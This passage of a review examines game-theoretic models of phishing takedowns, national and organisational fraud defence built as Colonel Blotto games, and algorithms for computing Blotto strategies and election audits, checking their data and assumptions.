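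Newer studies cover far more sites, but most measure something different. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) followed 690,502 phishing domains that appeared on blocklists between July 2021 and October 2024. The domains stayed accessible for an average of 11.5 days after detection.

Domains used in text-message scams last even longer. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) used messages that people had forwarded to 7726, a number for reporting spam. The 5,854 scam domains in the study had a median lifetime of 118 days. The median was 113 days for domains in fake delivery messages and 123 days for those in fake government messages.

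These figures don't show that takedowns have become slower since 2007. Moore and Clayton measured how long the fraudulent page stayed up after its first report, while the newer studies measure domain lifetimes. A domain can remain registered long after a hosting company has deleted the page. The averages are also hard to interpret without the medians. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* cites one earlier study in which the average lifetime was 12 days and the median was about half an hour.

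Detection also causes delay. Lim and colleagues found a median of 16.3 days between registration and detection for domains that criminals had registered themselves, and 86 days for hacked domains. Some of that time may have passed before the phishing page went up, so the figures don't show how long victims were at risk. But Lim and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that 75% of victims may reach a site before blocklists include it. If so, a takedown company that acts only after a site appears on a blocklist would be too late to protect most victims.

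Detection speed also varied widely. Fake sites for the US Postal Service and the Russian retailer Ozon appeared on blocklists fastest, after 1.4 and 1.3 days. On one blocklist, the average delay was over a year. The single probability P<sub>d</sub> in Chia and Chuang's model averages over these differences, although a phisher could choose to imitate brands that attract less attention.

### Do higher prices work better than faster removal?

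The formula for the best number of phishes also predicts how phishers respond to different defences. Halving the cost of a new phish raises the total by 41%, and raising detection from 50% to 75% cuts it by 29%. But if a company becomes strong enough to remove every known phish instead of three quarters of them, the total rises by 15%, because escaping detection becomes more valuable.

In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in real registrations. They studied 28,000 domains that criminals had registered for phishing, and compared the prices and rules of the registrars and domain endings the criminals chose. Each dollar off the registration fee was associated with a 49% increase in malicious domains, free extras such as web hosting with an 88% increase, and strict registration rules with a 63% decrease. The largest increase was at registrars that let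 customers use software to open accounts or buy domains automatically, which had about five times as many malicious domains.

The speed of removal, in contrast, made little difference to where phishers registered their domains. Nosyk and colleagues think this is because phishers can steal valuable passwords even when a site is online only briefly. That fits the evidence from 2007 that many victims respond on the first day. However, their study included only domains that registrars or registries had suspended within a month of the first report, so it can't show whether phishers prefer registrars that never act.

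The effect of prices may also be smaller than it looks. A cheap registrar can attract phishers from more expensive ones without changing the total number of phishes. Chia and Chuang's example from China was one such shift, and phishers later moved in the other direction. Lim and colleagues found that phishers used .cn much more after the provider Freenom stopped giving away free names under .tk and other endings.

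Even so, the case for raising domain registration fees is stronger than it was in 2011. Chia and Chuang rejected this as the main defence partly because 80% of attacks used hacked websites. In Lim and colleagues' data, criminals registered 66% of the phishing domains themselves. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first counts attacks and the second counts domains, and the newer study left out sites on free hosting platforms. But higher fees would affect a large part of today's phishing, especially if many registrars raised them together.

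### Finding the phishes that nobody reports

Detection has the greatest influence on the weak phisher's payoff, but it is the hardest part of the model to measure. To calculate P<sub>d</sub>, a researcher would have to know how many phishes nobody found. *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset of 67,502 scans of phishing and legitimate websites, has the same limitation, because its phishing sites come from public feeds, which include only the phishing that people notice and report.

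*PhiShark2026* suggests a way to study the second stage of the game. Repeated scans of the same domains would show when a phishing site becomes inactive, comes back, moves or disappears for good, and therefore how often phishers resist removal, which a single scan can't show.

Chia and his colleagues later studied whether ordinary internet users could help with detection. His doctoral thesis, *Information Security on the Web and App Platforms* (2012), presents the phishing game as a model of attack and defence on the web in general. The original paper had already suggested applying the game to illegal online pharmacies and to sites that recruit people to move stolen money, since defenders also have to find these sites and get them removed.

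Chia and Knapskog (2012), in *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security*, found that Web of Trust, a website-rating service that draws on user reports, identified bad domains more comprehensively than three automated services did. As on PhishTank, a few very active users did much of the work. Chia and Chuang (2012), in *Community-based web security*, then studied how serious and casual contributors complement each other.

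User reports have weaknesses of their own. Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, compared PhishTank with a private company's list and found PhishTank slightly less complete and much slower to reach decisions. Its dependence on a few active users also made it easier to manipulate. Chia and Chuang's model treats a phish as either detected or not, so a late report counts as much as an early one. But in the 2007 data, 58% of ordinary phishing sites were gone within a day, so a verdict that took a day would have come too late for them.

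## Can a Blotto model be filled with real crime data?

Chia and Chuang's phishing model depends on a detection rate that nobody can observe directly. Benkő and colleagues instead built two Blotto games around public figures. In the first, a government decides which kinds of fraud to warn its citizens about, and in the second, an organisation decides which forms of deception to prepare its staff for.

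Both games borrow from Routine Activity Theory, a criminological theory of opportunity that Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979. Under this theory, a crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is there to prevent it. In the Blotto version, the offender is the attacker, the targets are the battlefields, and the defender spends its budget on guardians. A guardian can be a person, a program or a rule, such as one requiring staff to ring back before paying an unexpected invoice.

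The second idea is a set of four scores called VIVA, which rate a target as an offender would see it. Value is what the offender can gain, inertia is the effort needed to move or compromise the target, visibility is how easily the offender can find it, and accessibility is how easily the offender can reach it. Criminologists usually apply these scores to people or objects, but Benkő and colleagues apply them to whole countries to estimate how many attackers each one draws.

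Routine Activity Theory fits awkwardly with a Blotto game because it describes offenders who take opportunities as they come across them, while a Blotto player plans the best use of a budget. Benkő and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the game as an approximation built on the criminological inputs.

### Turning a country into a game

The battlefields in the national game are five types of fraud. Their sizes come from a survey that Parti, Dearden and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Sectional Survey of Cybercriminology*, released as a public dataset. It covers 4,200 people in Hungary, Finland and the United States, who answered in April 2022. Benkő and colleagues took the percentage who had met each fraud in the past year and scaled the five figures to whole numbers that add up to 20. The sizes are in brackets:

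| Fraud type | Hungary | Finland | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech support scam | 3.7% (2) | 12.2% (4) | 21.9% (4) |
| Caller posing as a grandchild | 2.5% (1) | 3.3% (1) | 17.2% (3) |
| Government impersonation | 19.6% (9) | 26.4% (9) | 32.1% (6) |
| Investment fraud | 10.0% (5) | 8.6% (3) | 18.1% (4) |
| Romance fraud | 5.9% (3) | 6.8% (3) | 17.1% (3) |

The scaling hides how common fraud is overall. Romance fraud has size 3 in all three countries, though Americans encountered it almost three times as often as Hungarians.

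The defender's troops depend on cybersecurity spending per million inhabitants. A country that spends less than €5 million gets 5 troops, one that spends between €5 million and €10 million gets 10, and one that spends more gets 15. The attacker's troops are the sum of the four VIVA scores:

| | Based on | Hungary | Finland | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Number of social media users | 2 | 1 | 5 |
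| Inertia | A global cybersecurity index; weaker security scores higher | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Value | National income per head | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Accessibility | Language and internet use | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **Attackers** | | 12 | 11 | 16 |
| **Defenders** | | 5 | 15 | 15 |

To find the best division, a program compares every possible defence with every possible attack and ranks the defences by how often they win. Benkő and colleagues don't spell out what counts as winning the whole game, but one simple rule reproduces the top percentage they report for each country. Each side places all its troops and never puts more on a fraud type than its size. The defender wins by having strictly more troops than the attacker on at least three of the five types. A tied type counts for neither side, and every attack carries equal weight. The best defences under this rule are:

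| | Tech support | Grandchild | Government | Investment | Romance | Attacks beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16 of 130 (12%) |
| Finland | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 115 of 155 (74%) |
| United States | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 17 of 68 (25%) |

Hungary leaves the two most common frauds undefended and concentrates its troops on the other three. The United States fills four fraud types to the limit and has one troop left for government impersonation. That troop achieves nothing because at least two attackers always go there, since the other four types have room for only 14 of the 16.

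Benkő and colleagues conclude that Hungary is short of money, Finland is a good example to follow, and the United States is only moderately well defended despite its enormous budget.

### An attacker who doesn't think

The percentages are averages over all attacks, so they show results against an opponent who picks a division at random, not equilibrium results. Benkő and colleagues chose this method because they wanted a defence that would do well against any attack, since attackers can change their plans during the months or years that an awareness campaign runs.

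But a campaign that runs for years also gives criminals time to notice what it covers. An attacker who knows Finland's division can send 0, 1, 4, 3 and 3 troops to the five types. Finland then wins only on tech support scams and ties on the other four. No other fixed division would win Finland a majority against an attacker who knew it, because the grandchild, investment and romance types can hold at most seven defenders between them, and seven of the eleven attackers are enough to tie or win all three.

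The survey asked people whether they had encountered a fraud, not whether they had lost money to it, so the answers also partly show where criminals already direct their effort. In Blotto terms, they are better evidence of how the attacker divides its forces than of the size of each battlefield. If Hungary's twelve attackers followed the survey's proportions, they would split about 1, 1, 5, 3 and 2 across the five battlefields. Hungary's recommended defence would then win only on tech support scams.

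### Moving one band

Because the spending bands are so wide, small changes in the statistics can have large effects. The table shows the best result for each country after one change, under the same rule:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary moves up a spending band (10 defenders) | 12% | 51% |
| Hungary improves its cybersecurity index by one band (11 attackers) | 12% | 14% |
| Finland passes 5 million social media users (12 attackers) | 74% | 66% |
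| The United States moves down a spending band (10 defenders) | 25% | 7% |
| The United States loses a point on any VIVA score (15 attackers) | 25% | 39% |

Hungary spends €2.26 million per million inhabitants. Benkő and colleagues estimate that it would need about €27 million more in total to reach the middle band. In the model, it would gain no troops until it had spent the full amount, and would then gain five at once. Benkő and colleagues defend the bands by arguing that institutions improve in jumps while criminal groups grow gradually. That may be true of institutions, but it doesn't explain why the jumps should come at €5 million and €10 million, or why each should be worth five troops.

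Finland, with 4.4 million social media users, is close to a threshold. Another 600,000 users would raise its number of attackers in the model from 11 to 12.

The spending figures may not measure fraud prevention. They come from an online map run by an EU project called COcyber, and the indicator is named "Share of Cybersecurity Projects Budget per Million People". *Securing Europe's Digital Future*, by the project's coordinator, 28DIGITAL, describes a platform with a "funding observatory" that links civilian and military cybersecurity. A country could score well by winning research grants without warning pensioners about scammers who pose as their grandchildren. The map doesn't cover the United States, so Benkő and colleagues used a separate rating of government capacity to place the country in the top band.

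The two budgets are also mismatched. Defence spending is per head, but visibility depends on the total number of social media users, so a large country attracts more attackers without getting more defenders. This accounts for four of the five extra attackers that the United States faces compared with Finland. If both countries had a visibility score of 1, the American defence in the table would beat 73% of attacks, nearly the same as Finland's 74%, so the contrast between them is mostly due to population.

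Benkő and colleagues use the total number of users because a larger population is more likely to contain a given criminal's next victim. This is reasonable for counting attacks on a country, but less so when that count is compared with a defence budget divided by population.

### What a tie means

The tie rule has an even larger effect. If a tie counted as a successful defence, the recommended American and Finnish divisions would hold four of the five fraud types against any attack, because they fill those four types to the limit, which the attacker can't exceed. Hungary's success rate would rise from 12% to 77%, and with a sixth troop it would be certain to hold three types.

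A modeller of guards and intruders can at least ask whether one guard stops one intruder, but no survey or budget shows what happens when three troops' worth of public warnings are set against three troops' worth of romance fraud. The ranking of the three countries therefore depends partly on a convention that the data can't settle.

### Are all frauds equally bad?

The national game treats the loss of any fraud type as equally costly. Benkő and colleagues admit that this may be a simplification but argue that a state should ideally protect each group of potential victims similarly. Treating people equally would lead to a different rule, because eight times as many Hungarians encountered government impersonation as encountered the fake-grandchild scam. The three types that Hungary defends against make up only 29% of the encounters Hungarian respondents reported.

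The money lost is even more unequal. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3, lists these American losses for 2025:

| Fraud type | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion |
| Tech and customer support | $2.1 billion |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million |
| Government impersonation | $798 million |

Grandparent scams, in which the scammer poses as a grandchild, have no separate entry among the ten costliest crimes on the list. Government impersonation is the most common of the five frauds in the survey, but investment fraud costs almost eleven times as much.

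If Hungarian losses follow a similar pattern, the recommended plan leaves the most expensive fraud undefended. If Hungary instead put all five of its troops on investment fraud, it would win there against 82% of attacks and tie against the rest. Under the model's rule, this plan scores zero because it can never win three types.

These figures come from complaints to an American agency, and many victims never complain, so the figures can't simply replace the equal values in a Hungarian model. But the equal values are also an estimate, and they appear to be a poor one for losses.

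### One criminal, many criminals

Like Chia and Chuang's single phisher, the attacker in both games represents all criminals. But a gang that runs fake technical support calls may be unable to move its staff into romance fraud when a government campaign makes the calls less profitable. If separate gangs each stick to one kind of fraud, the defender faces five fairly predictable opponents and is no longer playing a Blotto game. It can put each extra troop wherever it prevents the most harm, without needing secrecy or randomisation.

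The model also gives each country its own attacker, whose strength depends only on that country. In reality the same gang can choose between Finns and Hungarians, so a successful Finnish campaign against fraud might lead gangs to target Hungary more. Benkő and colleagues list this kind of independence among the model's limitations, along with treating criminals and state-sponsored groups as one player.

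### How far to trust the survey

Cybercrime surveys have a poor reputation because a few false or mistaken answers about a rare event can greatly inflate a national estimate. Benkő and colleagues reply that they need only relative risk, not absolute rates. This is a good defence of the battlefield sizes, because they depend only on how the five percentages compare within a country.

Benkő and colleagues also point to checks on the quality of the American sample. Parti, Dearden and Hawdon tested paid online panels in *Perspectives of Paid Panel Survey Research in Cybercrime Victimization and Offending* (2024), and found that samples from the same panel company matched US census figures and predicted the 2020 presidential election. However, such panels are not random samples, and these checks cover only American data.

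Comparing the five percentages also assumes that the questions measure the same thing. The question on government impersonation asks about emails from "a legitimate company or institution", such as a tax office or bank, that request personal information. That includes ordinary bank phishing, and a respondent could also answer yes because of a genuine email. The government impersonation battlefield, the largest in every country, may therefore be too large.

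Rounding adds some noise. In the United States, investment fraud gets size 4 and romance fraud size 3 because of a difference of about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 1,400.

### Eight ways into an organisation

The second game replaces fraud types with eight ways to deceive an organisation:

- deceiving its customers or users
- misusing the accounts of its staff
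- getting into its buildings
- creating false urgency
- slowly winning the trust of key employees
- going through a supplier
- posing as an authority
- manipulating a critical operator, meaning someone who can halt the whole operation

Each route gets a size, based on how many staff are exposed to it, and a value from 1 (an easily repaired inconvenience) to 4 (the organisation can no longer operate). The attacker gets up to 24 troops, based on a more detailed set of VIVA scores, and the defender gets up to 20.

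This time the attacker responds to the defender. Benkő and colleagues sampled many ways for each side to divide its resources and used regret matching, a method in which simulated players repeatedly shift towards divisions that would have done better in earlier rounds. The players' average play approximates a mixed-strategy equilibrium.

They applied the game to five anonymised organisations, using public information about each:

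| Organisation | Share of IT budget spent on security | Defenders v attackers | Where the defender is ahead on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrightLine Energy, an electricity distributor | 15% | 15 v 16 | 4 of 8 routes |
| Oak & Pine, a family wood processor | 5% | 5 v 10 | 1 of 8 |
| GlobalShield Insurance, an international insurer | 20% | 20 v 19 | 6 of 8 |
| ForwardThink, a small think tank | 10% | 10 v 12 | 2 of 6 |
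| CivicWatch, a city body that manages public spaces | 12% | 12 v 16 | 4 of 8 |

ForwardThink has only six routes because it has no offices to enter and no ordinary users to deceive. Benkő and colleagues advise Oak & Pine to at least double its defences and CivicWatch to raise its security spending by 40–50%, enough for 17 troops. They advise GlobalShield to keep its spending as it is.

Two of the cases contain arithmetic errors. BrightLine's four stronger routes are worth 14 in total and its four weaker routes 13, but Benkő and colleagues swap these totals and conclude that the attacker can do more harm. ForwardThink's battlefield sizes add up to 18, but the method requires 24.

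In all five cases, the defender has one troop for each percentage point of its IT budget spent on security. Oak & Pine could therefore double its troops by halving its IT budget while spending the same amount on security. The advice to GlobalShield has a related problem, because the model includes no price for a troop or monetary value for a loss and so can't show that any level of spending is optimal.

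The values are also hard to add up, because losing any route of value 4 by definition leaves the organisation unable to operate. BrightLine has four such routes, and the attacker is ahead on one of them, the supply chain. Taken literally, the definition makes these four routes a weakest-link network and puts BrightLine in much more danger than an even split of the eight routes suggests.

Benkő and colleagues list several other limits. Both games last a single round, the larger force always wins a battlefield, and training costs the same for every kind of employee. Their attack categories may miss new methods that use generative AI. They also warn that regret matching has no formal guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. That is too pessimistic if the game is zero-sum, because the players' average strategies then converge to one. The sampling is a bigger concern, because the equilibrium covers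 only the divisions that the program drew.

They suggest that organisations replace the public figures with their own data, and propose field experiments to test whether the recommended plans work. An organisation's own records could show how often each kind of deception is tried and what it costs when it succeeds, which would make the sizes and values much more accurate. The contest rule would still have no data behind it until someone measured how many fewer employees fall for a fake invoice after a given amount of training. The results are unlikely to match the rule, under which every attempt succeeds until the defender has more troops than the attacker, and none succeeds after that.

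## Should a defender aim for the best average result?

In the national fraud game, a defence succeeds if it wins at least three of the five fraud types, and a fourth win adds nothing. Most of the other models judge a strategy by its average result. Behnezhad and colleagues use a US presidential election, in which a candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes, to show that strategies with the same average can differ greatly in how often they win. A strategy that wins 270 votes half the time and 290 the other half averages 280 votes and always wins the presidency. A strategy that wins 260 votes nine times out of ten and 460 the tenth time also averages 280, but it loses the election 90% of the time.

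A strategy with a higher average result can even have a lower chance of winning. A candidate who always wins 268 electoral votes has a higher average than one who wins 270 votes 90% of the time and none otherwise, but always falls short of the 270 needed to win the presidency.

Behnezhad and colleagues define a (u, p)-maxmin strategy as one that secures a payoff of at least u with probability at least p, whatever the opponent does. A US presidential candidate, who needs 270 electoral votes to win, should look for a (270, p)-maxmin strategy with the highest possible p. An ordinary maxmin strategy instead maximises the average payoff a player can guarantee.

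A defender should aim for the best average when results add up over time. For a retailer that suffers hundreds of small thefts a year, good and bad days can even out. A hospital that needs at least one working generator can't make up for a total failure by having three working generators the next day, so it should care about the probability that at least one works.

### One intruder and nine guards

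Behnezhad and colleagues constructed a family of games in which the two aims lead to completely different strategies. In one of them, an intruder faces nine guards at 28 sites. Ten of the sites are very valuable, say worth 100 each, and the other 18 are worth 1 each. Ties go to the larger army, so a single guard holds a site. The table shows what the intruder can count on if the guards know the intruder's scheme and respond as well as possible:

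| Where the intruder goes | Chance of taking a site | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| A random valuable site | 10% | 10 |
| A random ordinary site | 50% | 0.5 |
| A random site out of all 28 | 68% | 4.2 |

The guards can cover nine of the ten valuable sites, so an intruder who attacks only those succeeds one time in ten. This still gives the intruder the best average result as long as a valuable site is worth more than ten ordinary ones. But an intruder who only needs to take one site, whatever its value, succeeds five times as often by picking an ordinary site at random, because nine guards can cover only half of them. That is enough for the proof, though picking from all 28 sites works even better.

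The gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a defender has 99 guards for 100 sufficiently valuable sites and 198 ordinary ones. An attacker who aims for the best average result targets a random valuable site and takes something 1% of the time. Targeting a random ordinary site would succeed half the time even if all the guards were at ordinary sites.

An intruder who can come back every night should probably accept the 10% chance. After 22 nights, the chance that the intruder has taken nothing is below 10%, and the average gain is 220.

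The defender has to make the same choice. To keep the average loss down, it should place its nine guards at random among the ten valuable sites. The loss then averages at most 10, but the ordinary sites are all unguarded, so an intruder who only wants to break in somewhere can always do so. Guarding nine of the 28 sites at random cuts the chance of a break-in to 68%, the lowest possible, but an intruder who attacks a valuable site then gains 68 on average.

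### When a good average is enough

A defender who is far ahead faces less of a conflict. In the earlier example with ten equal sites, a defender with eight times the attacker's budget loses at most 0.4 sites on average. The chance of losing any site can't be higher than the average number lost, so this defender keeps all ten sites at least 60% of the time. An attacker who sends everything to one site succeeds against this defence exactly 40% of the time. No other defence could guarantee keeping all ten sites more than 80% of the time, because the defender can match the attacker's whole budget at only eight sites.

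Behnezhad and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, but the guarantee is too weak for a candidate who needs a majority. If some strategy secures half the total value at least half the time, then the strategy with the best average result secures at least an eighth of the total value at least an eighth of the time.

### How to compute the best average

There are far too many ways to divide 100 units among ten battlefields to list them all. In *From Duels to Battlefields*, Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016) gave the first algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the numbers of units and battlefields.

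Like Roberson, Ahmadinejad and colleagues worked with the probability of each amount at each battlefield instead of with whole divisions. For 100 units and ten battlefields, that takes 1,010 probabilities, one for each amount from 0 to 100 at each battlefield. The hard part is again to tell which lists of probabilities come from a real strategy that never overspends. They used a linear program, which finds the best value of a quantity subject to linear conditions. But their program has exponentially many conditions, and the running time grows as N<sup>12</sup>K<sup>4</sup> for N units and K battlefields. If that formula is taken literally, the example needs 10<sup>28</sup> steps, which would take over 300 million years at a trillion steps a second.

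*Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game* (Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) made the calculation practical by going through the battlefields one at a time and recording how many units the player has used so far. Each complete division of the units is then a path through a network, from no units used to all units used. A mixed strategy is a flow of probability along these paths. The only conditions are that no flow is negative and that whatever flows into a point also flows out.

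The earlier game with two guards and three sites shows how such a flow works as a set of instructions:

1. At site 1, post a guard with probability 2/3.
2. At site 2, post a guard with probability 1/2 if site 1 has one, and with certainty if it doesn't.
3. At site 3, post a guard if one is left.

These steps produce each of the three good postings a third of the time and always use exactly two guards.

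The opponent's best reply is also a path. The program calculates the average win from each amount at each battlefield, then finds the path with the highest total. The whole linear program has on the order of N<sup>2</sup>K variables and conditions, or about 100,000 in the example. Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues proved that no linear program for this problem can be smaller by more than a constant factor. Their results on equal battlefields were close to Roberson's formulas for divisible budgets.

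The method also works with several kinds of resource, such as money and staff, but the number of variables grows quickly. With 100 units of each of two resources, the example has about a billion variables. If players can keep what they don't spend, the game can be converted into an ordinary Blotto game with one extra battlefield. Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026) cite this result, by Kaźmierowski, in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*.

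For very large budgets, an approximate equilibrium is faster to compute. *Sampling Equilibria* (Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) simulates players who learn from repeated rounds, as in Benkő and colleagues' game for organisations. The algorithm doesn't list every way to divide the budget, and its running time barely grows with the number of units.

Bichler and Ghosh show that cutting divisible budgets into very small units can fail to solve the game. In their example with two battlefields, however small the units, the solution for whole units can let one player gain a twelfth of the total value by sending an amount in between. Such a solution puts some probability on exact amounts, so an opponent can turn ties into wins by sending slightly more. Their own algorithm avoids this problem, but for ten battlefields and an error of at most 1% of the total value, the main term in its running time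 is about a trillion steps. If no battlefield is worth more than Rw/(2Rs) of the total, they can compute an exact equilibrium in time proportional to the number of battlefields.

### Why the best chance is harder to find

If the player's payoff were 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it, maximizing the average payoff would also maximize the chance of reaching the target. But the payoff would no longer be a sum over battlefields, so the probabilities at each battlefield would not be enough to determine the average, and the methods above would not apply.

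Suppose two intruders face guards who choose among six plans with equal probability. There are three sites, and the guards put three people at each site they protect, so the intruders can succeed only at an unguarded site:

| Site | Plans that leave it unguarded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 6 |

The intruders get the highest average, 7/6 sites, by attacking site 1, which is open most often, and either of the others. But if they choose sites 1 and 2, they fail under plan 6, and if they choose sites 1 and 3, they fail under plan 5. Sites 2 and 3 give a lower average of one site, but every plan leaves one of them open, so the intruders always succeed.

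The intruders therefore have to look at how the plans overlap to find the best chance. With ten intruders and 50 sites, they have more than ten billion sets of ten sites to compare.

This is the maximum coverage problem, which involves picking a limited number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. Behnezhad and colleagues show how to turn any such problem into a Blotto game, with a battlefield for each set and an enemy plan for each item. Finding the best reply to a known mixed strategy is therefore NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found such an algorithm in decades of trying.

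This doesn't prove that the game itself is hard to solve, because in rare cases a game is easier to solve than the best-reply problem inside it. Behnezhad and colleagues treat their result as evidence of hardness and leave a direct proof as an open problem.

### Approximate guarantees

They looked instead for strategies that come within a known factor of the best. In the table, some strategy reaches a payoff of u with probability p, and K is the number of battlefields:

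| Game | Payoff their method secures | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units, p = 1 | u/2 | 1 |
| Whole units, equal battlefields | u/8 | p/2 |
| Whole units, any values | u/(16(⌈log<sub>2</sub>K⌉ + 1)) | p/4 |
| Divisible budgets, p = 1 | u | 1 |
| Divisible budgets, any values | u/8 | p/8 |

When p is 1, randomising doesn't help, because every division the player might use has to reach the target against every possible reply. With divisible budgets, a division does this exactly when the player's forces add up to more than the opponent's whole budget in every group of battlefields whose combined loss would make the player miss the target. The earlier defender of three missile sites, who won ties, used the same idea by putting half the attacker's budget at each site.

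For other values of p, Behnezhad and colleagues split the battlefields into high-value and low-value ones. With divisible budgets, a battlefield has high value if it is worth at least u/8, so winning any one high-value battlefield is enough for the guarantee. The player can then ignore the differences between the high-value battlefields and send the whole budget to one of them at random.

A low-value battlefield is not enough by itself, so the player sorts the low-value battlefields into groups worth between u/2 and 5u/8. It picks one group at random and divides its whole budget within the group in proportion to value. If the opponent sends that group no more than three quarters of the player's budget, the player wins at least a quarter of the group's value, which is again at least u/8.

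The player chooses the high-value battlefields with probability 1/4 and the low-value groups with probability 3/4. The opponent doesn't know which the player will choose and lacks the resources to block both. In the game with 28 sites and a target of 1, every site counts as high-value, so the method sends the intruder to one of the 28 at random, which is the best possible strategy.

In other games, the guarantee may be too weak to use. The US presidential election has 51 contests, so with whole units the target of 270 electoral votes shrinks to 2.4, fewer than the smallest state has. With divisible budgets it shrinks to about 34, which is still far too few to win. One of the open problems Behnezhad and colleagues list is to find an algorithm that keeps the target fixed and approximates only the probability.

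The loss in the probability of success can be just as serious. If a strategy exists that succeeds 96% of the time, a method that guarantees only an eighth of that may succeed just 12% of the time, raising the chance of failure from 4% to 88%. The defender would then see 22 times as many failures, even though a factor of eight may be respectable in the theory of algorithms. Behnezhad and colleagues point out this weakness and leave open whether any algorithm can limit the increase in failures. Their figures are worst cases, though, and the method may do much better in a particular game.

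### A few prepared plans

A defender may be unable to mix thousands of plans, because each one could need its own equipment, training or contracts. Behnezhad, Blum and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games*, studied players who can prepare only a small, fixed number of plans.

In their example, a player with four troops faces an opponent with six, who also wins ties. Three battlefields are worth 5 each and the fourth is worth 10, and the player wants at least 10 in total. The following four plans achieve this 40% of the time:

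| Probability | Battlefield 1 (worth 5) | Battlefield 2 (worth 5) | Battlefield 3 (worth 5) | Battlefield 4 (worth 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The opponent needs four troops on battlefield 4 to stop the plan in the first row. The remaining two can stop only one of the other three plans, so the player still succeeds with probability 2/5. If the opponent puts fewer than four troops there, the first plan alone gives the player a 2/5 chance of success.

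A computer search found that no four plans with equal probabilities could guarantee more than 25%. With three plans or fewer, equal probabilities are always good enough.

For any fixed number of plans, their algorithm loses none of the probability and comes as close to the target payoff as the user likes. This is much better than the factors of eight, but it isn't enough for an election, where a candidate who gets 99% of the 270 votes needed still loses. They can find an exact solution when budgets are divisible and battlefields are equal.

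The guarantee compares the result only with the best result possible using the same number of plans, and even that best result may be poor. In the game with 28 sites, an intruder with nine plans or fewer never succeeds against guards who know the plans, because nine guards can cover nine sites. Ten plans give a 10% chance of success, and reaching 68% takes all 28.

### Games that may have no fast solution

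Even the best average becomes hard to compute if the troops are not interchangeable. *Computational Analyses of the Electoral College* (Dehghani, Saleh and colleagues, 2021) considers troops whose strength depends on where they go, such as tanks and submarines, or security analysts who know different systems. Finding the best reply is then NP-hard, even when the opponent's division of troops is fixed and known. Approximating the best result to within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of troops, or about ten for 100 troops, is also hard.

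Dehghani and colleagues get around this by letting the player use each troop several times. For any small loss of payoff the player accepts, a fixed number of copies of each troop is enough. If the battlefields are all alike, a small percentage of extra strength is enough to match the best result. A security manager could read this extra strength as the additional staff needed to make up for an imperfect schedule, although a real team can't always hire more people with the same skills.

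Linked systems may be harder still. In a 2019 paper, Behnezhad, Blum and colleagues consider a game whose payoff can be any function of the two whole divisions, and prove that no algorithm can solve every such game in polynomial time. Their proof uses artificial payoffs, so it doesn't rule out fast methods for a particular power grid or telephone network. They conjecture that the ordinary game is equally hard for both aims. This doesn't contradict the 2016 algorithms, because their running time depends on the number of troops, while the conjecture measures time against the length of the game's description, and a million troops takes only seven digits to write.

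The algorithms for the best average result also depend on the game being constant-sum. In a game where both sides can lose, finding an equilibrium is often PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding one in an arbitrary two-player game, for which nobody knows a fast method. Pollatos and Kontogiannis proved that even finding an approximate equilibrium is this hard in Blotto games with only two battlefields, if the payoff at each can take a few levels instead of just a win or a loss. (They developed the first versions of their proofs with ChatGPT.) A fast approximate method exists if the sum of the two players' payoffs has a simple enough structure.

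With more than two players, the tie rule can determine whether a game is easy to solve. Pollatos and Kontogiannis consider winner-take-all games in which each player has its own values for the battlefields. If every player who ties for first place gets the battlefield's full value, a fast algorithm finds an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. If tied players split the value equally, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard with only five players. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values*, found that with many players the problem is hard even if each has just three units, but easy if each has one. A model of several phishing gangs and several takedown companies could therefore be much harder to solve than Chia and Chuang's two-player game.

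A game between a company and a thief who value the same records differently lies between these results. It has only two players and an ordinary winner-take-all rule, but it isn't constant-sum. Pollatos and Kontogiannis list as an open question whether a fast algorithm can find even an approximate equilibrium of this game when the budgets come in whole units.

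## How much protection can a few audits give an election?

Behnezhad and colleagues found a method for an auditor who wants to stop a hacker from changing the winner of an election. Without relaxing that goal, the method gives the auditor at least 63% of the best possible probability of achieving it. This is a much stronger guarantee than their methods provide for ordinary Blotto games.

### The rules of the auditing game

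In the auditing game, a hacker who supports the losing candidate alters the results in some of the states the candidate lost. The auditor inspects at most m states, without knowing which ones the hacker altered.

If the auditor inspects even one altered state, the hacker gets nothing and the auditor gets all the votes at stake. Otherwise, the hacker gets the votes of every altered state and the auditor gets the rest. (The votes at stake are those of the states that the hacker's candidate lost. The formal definition in the paper mistakenly counts the states that this candidate won, which the hacker has no reason to alter.)

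The altered states are like a weakest-link network in which the attacker, rather than the defender, needs every part to survive, so the auditor only has to detect one altered state to defeat the attack.

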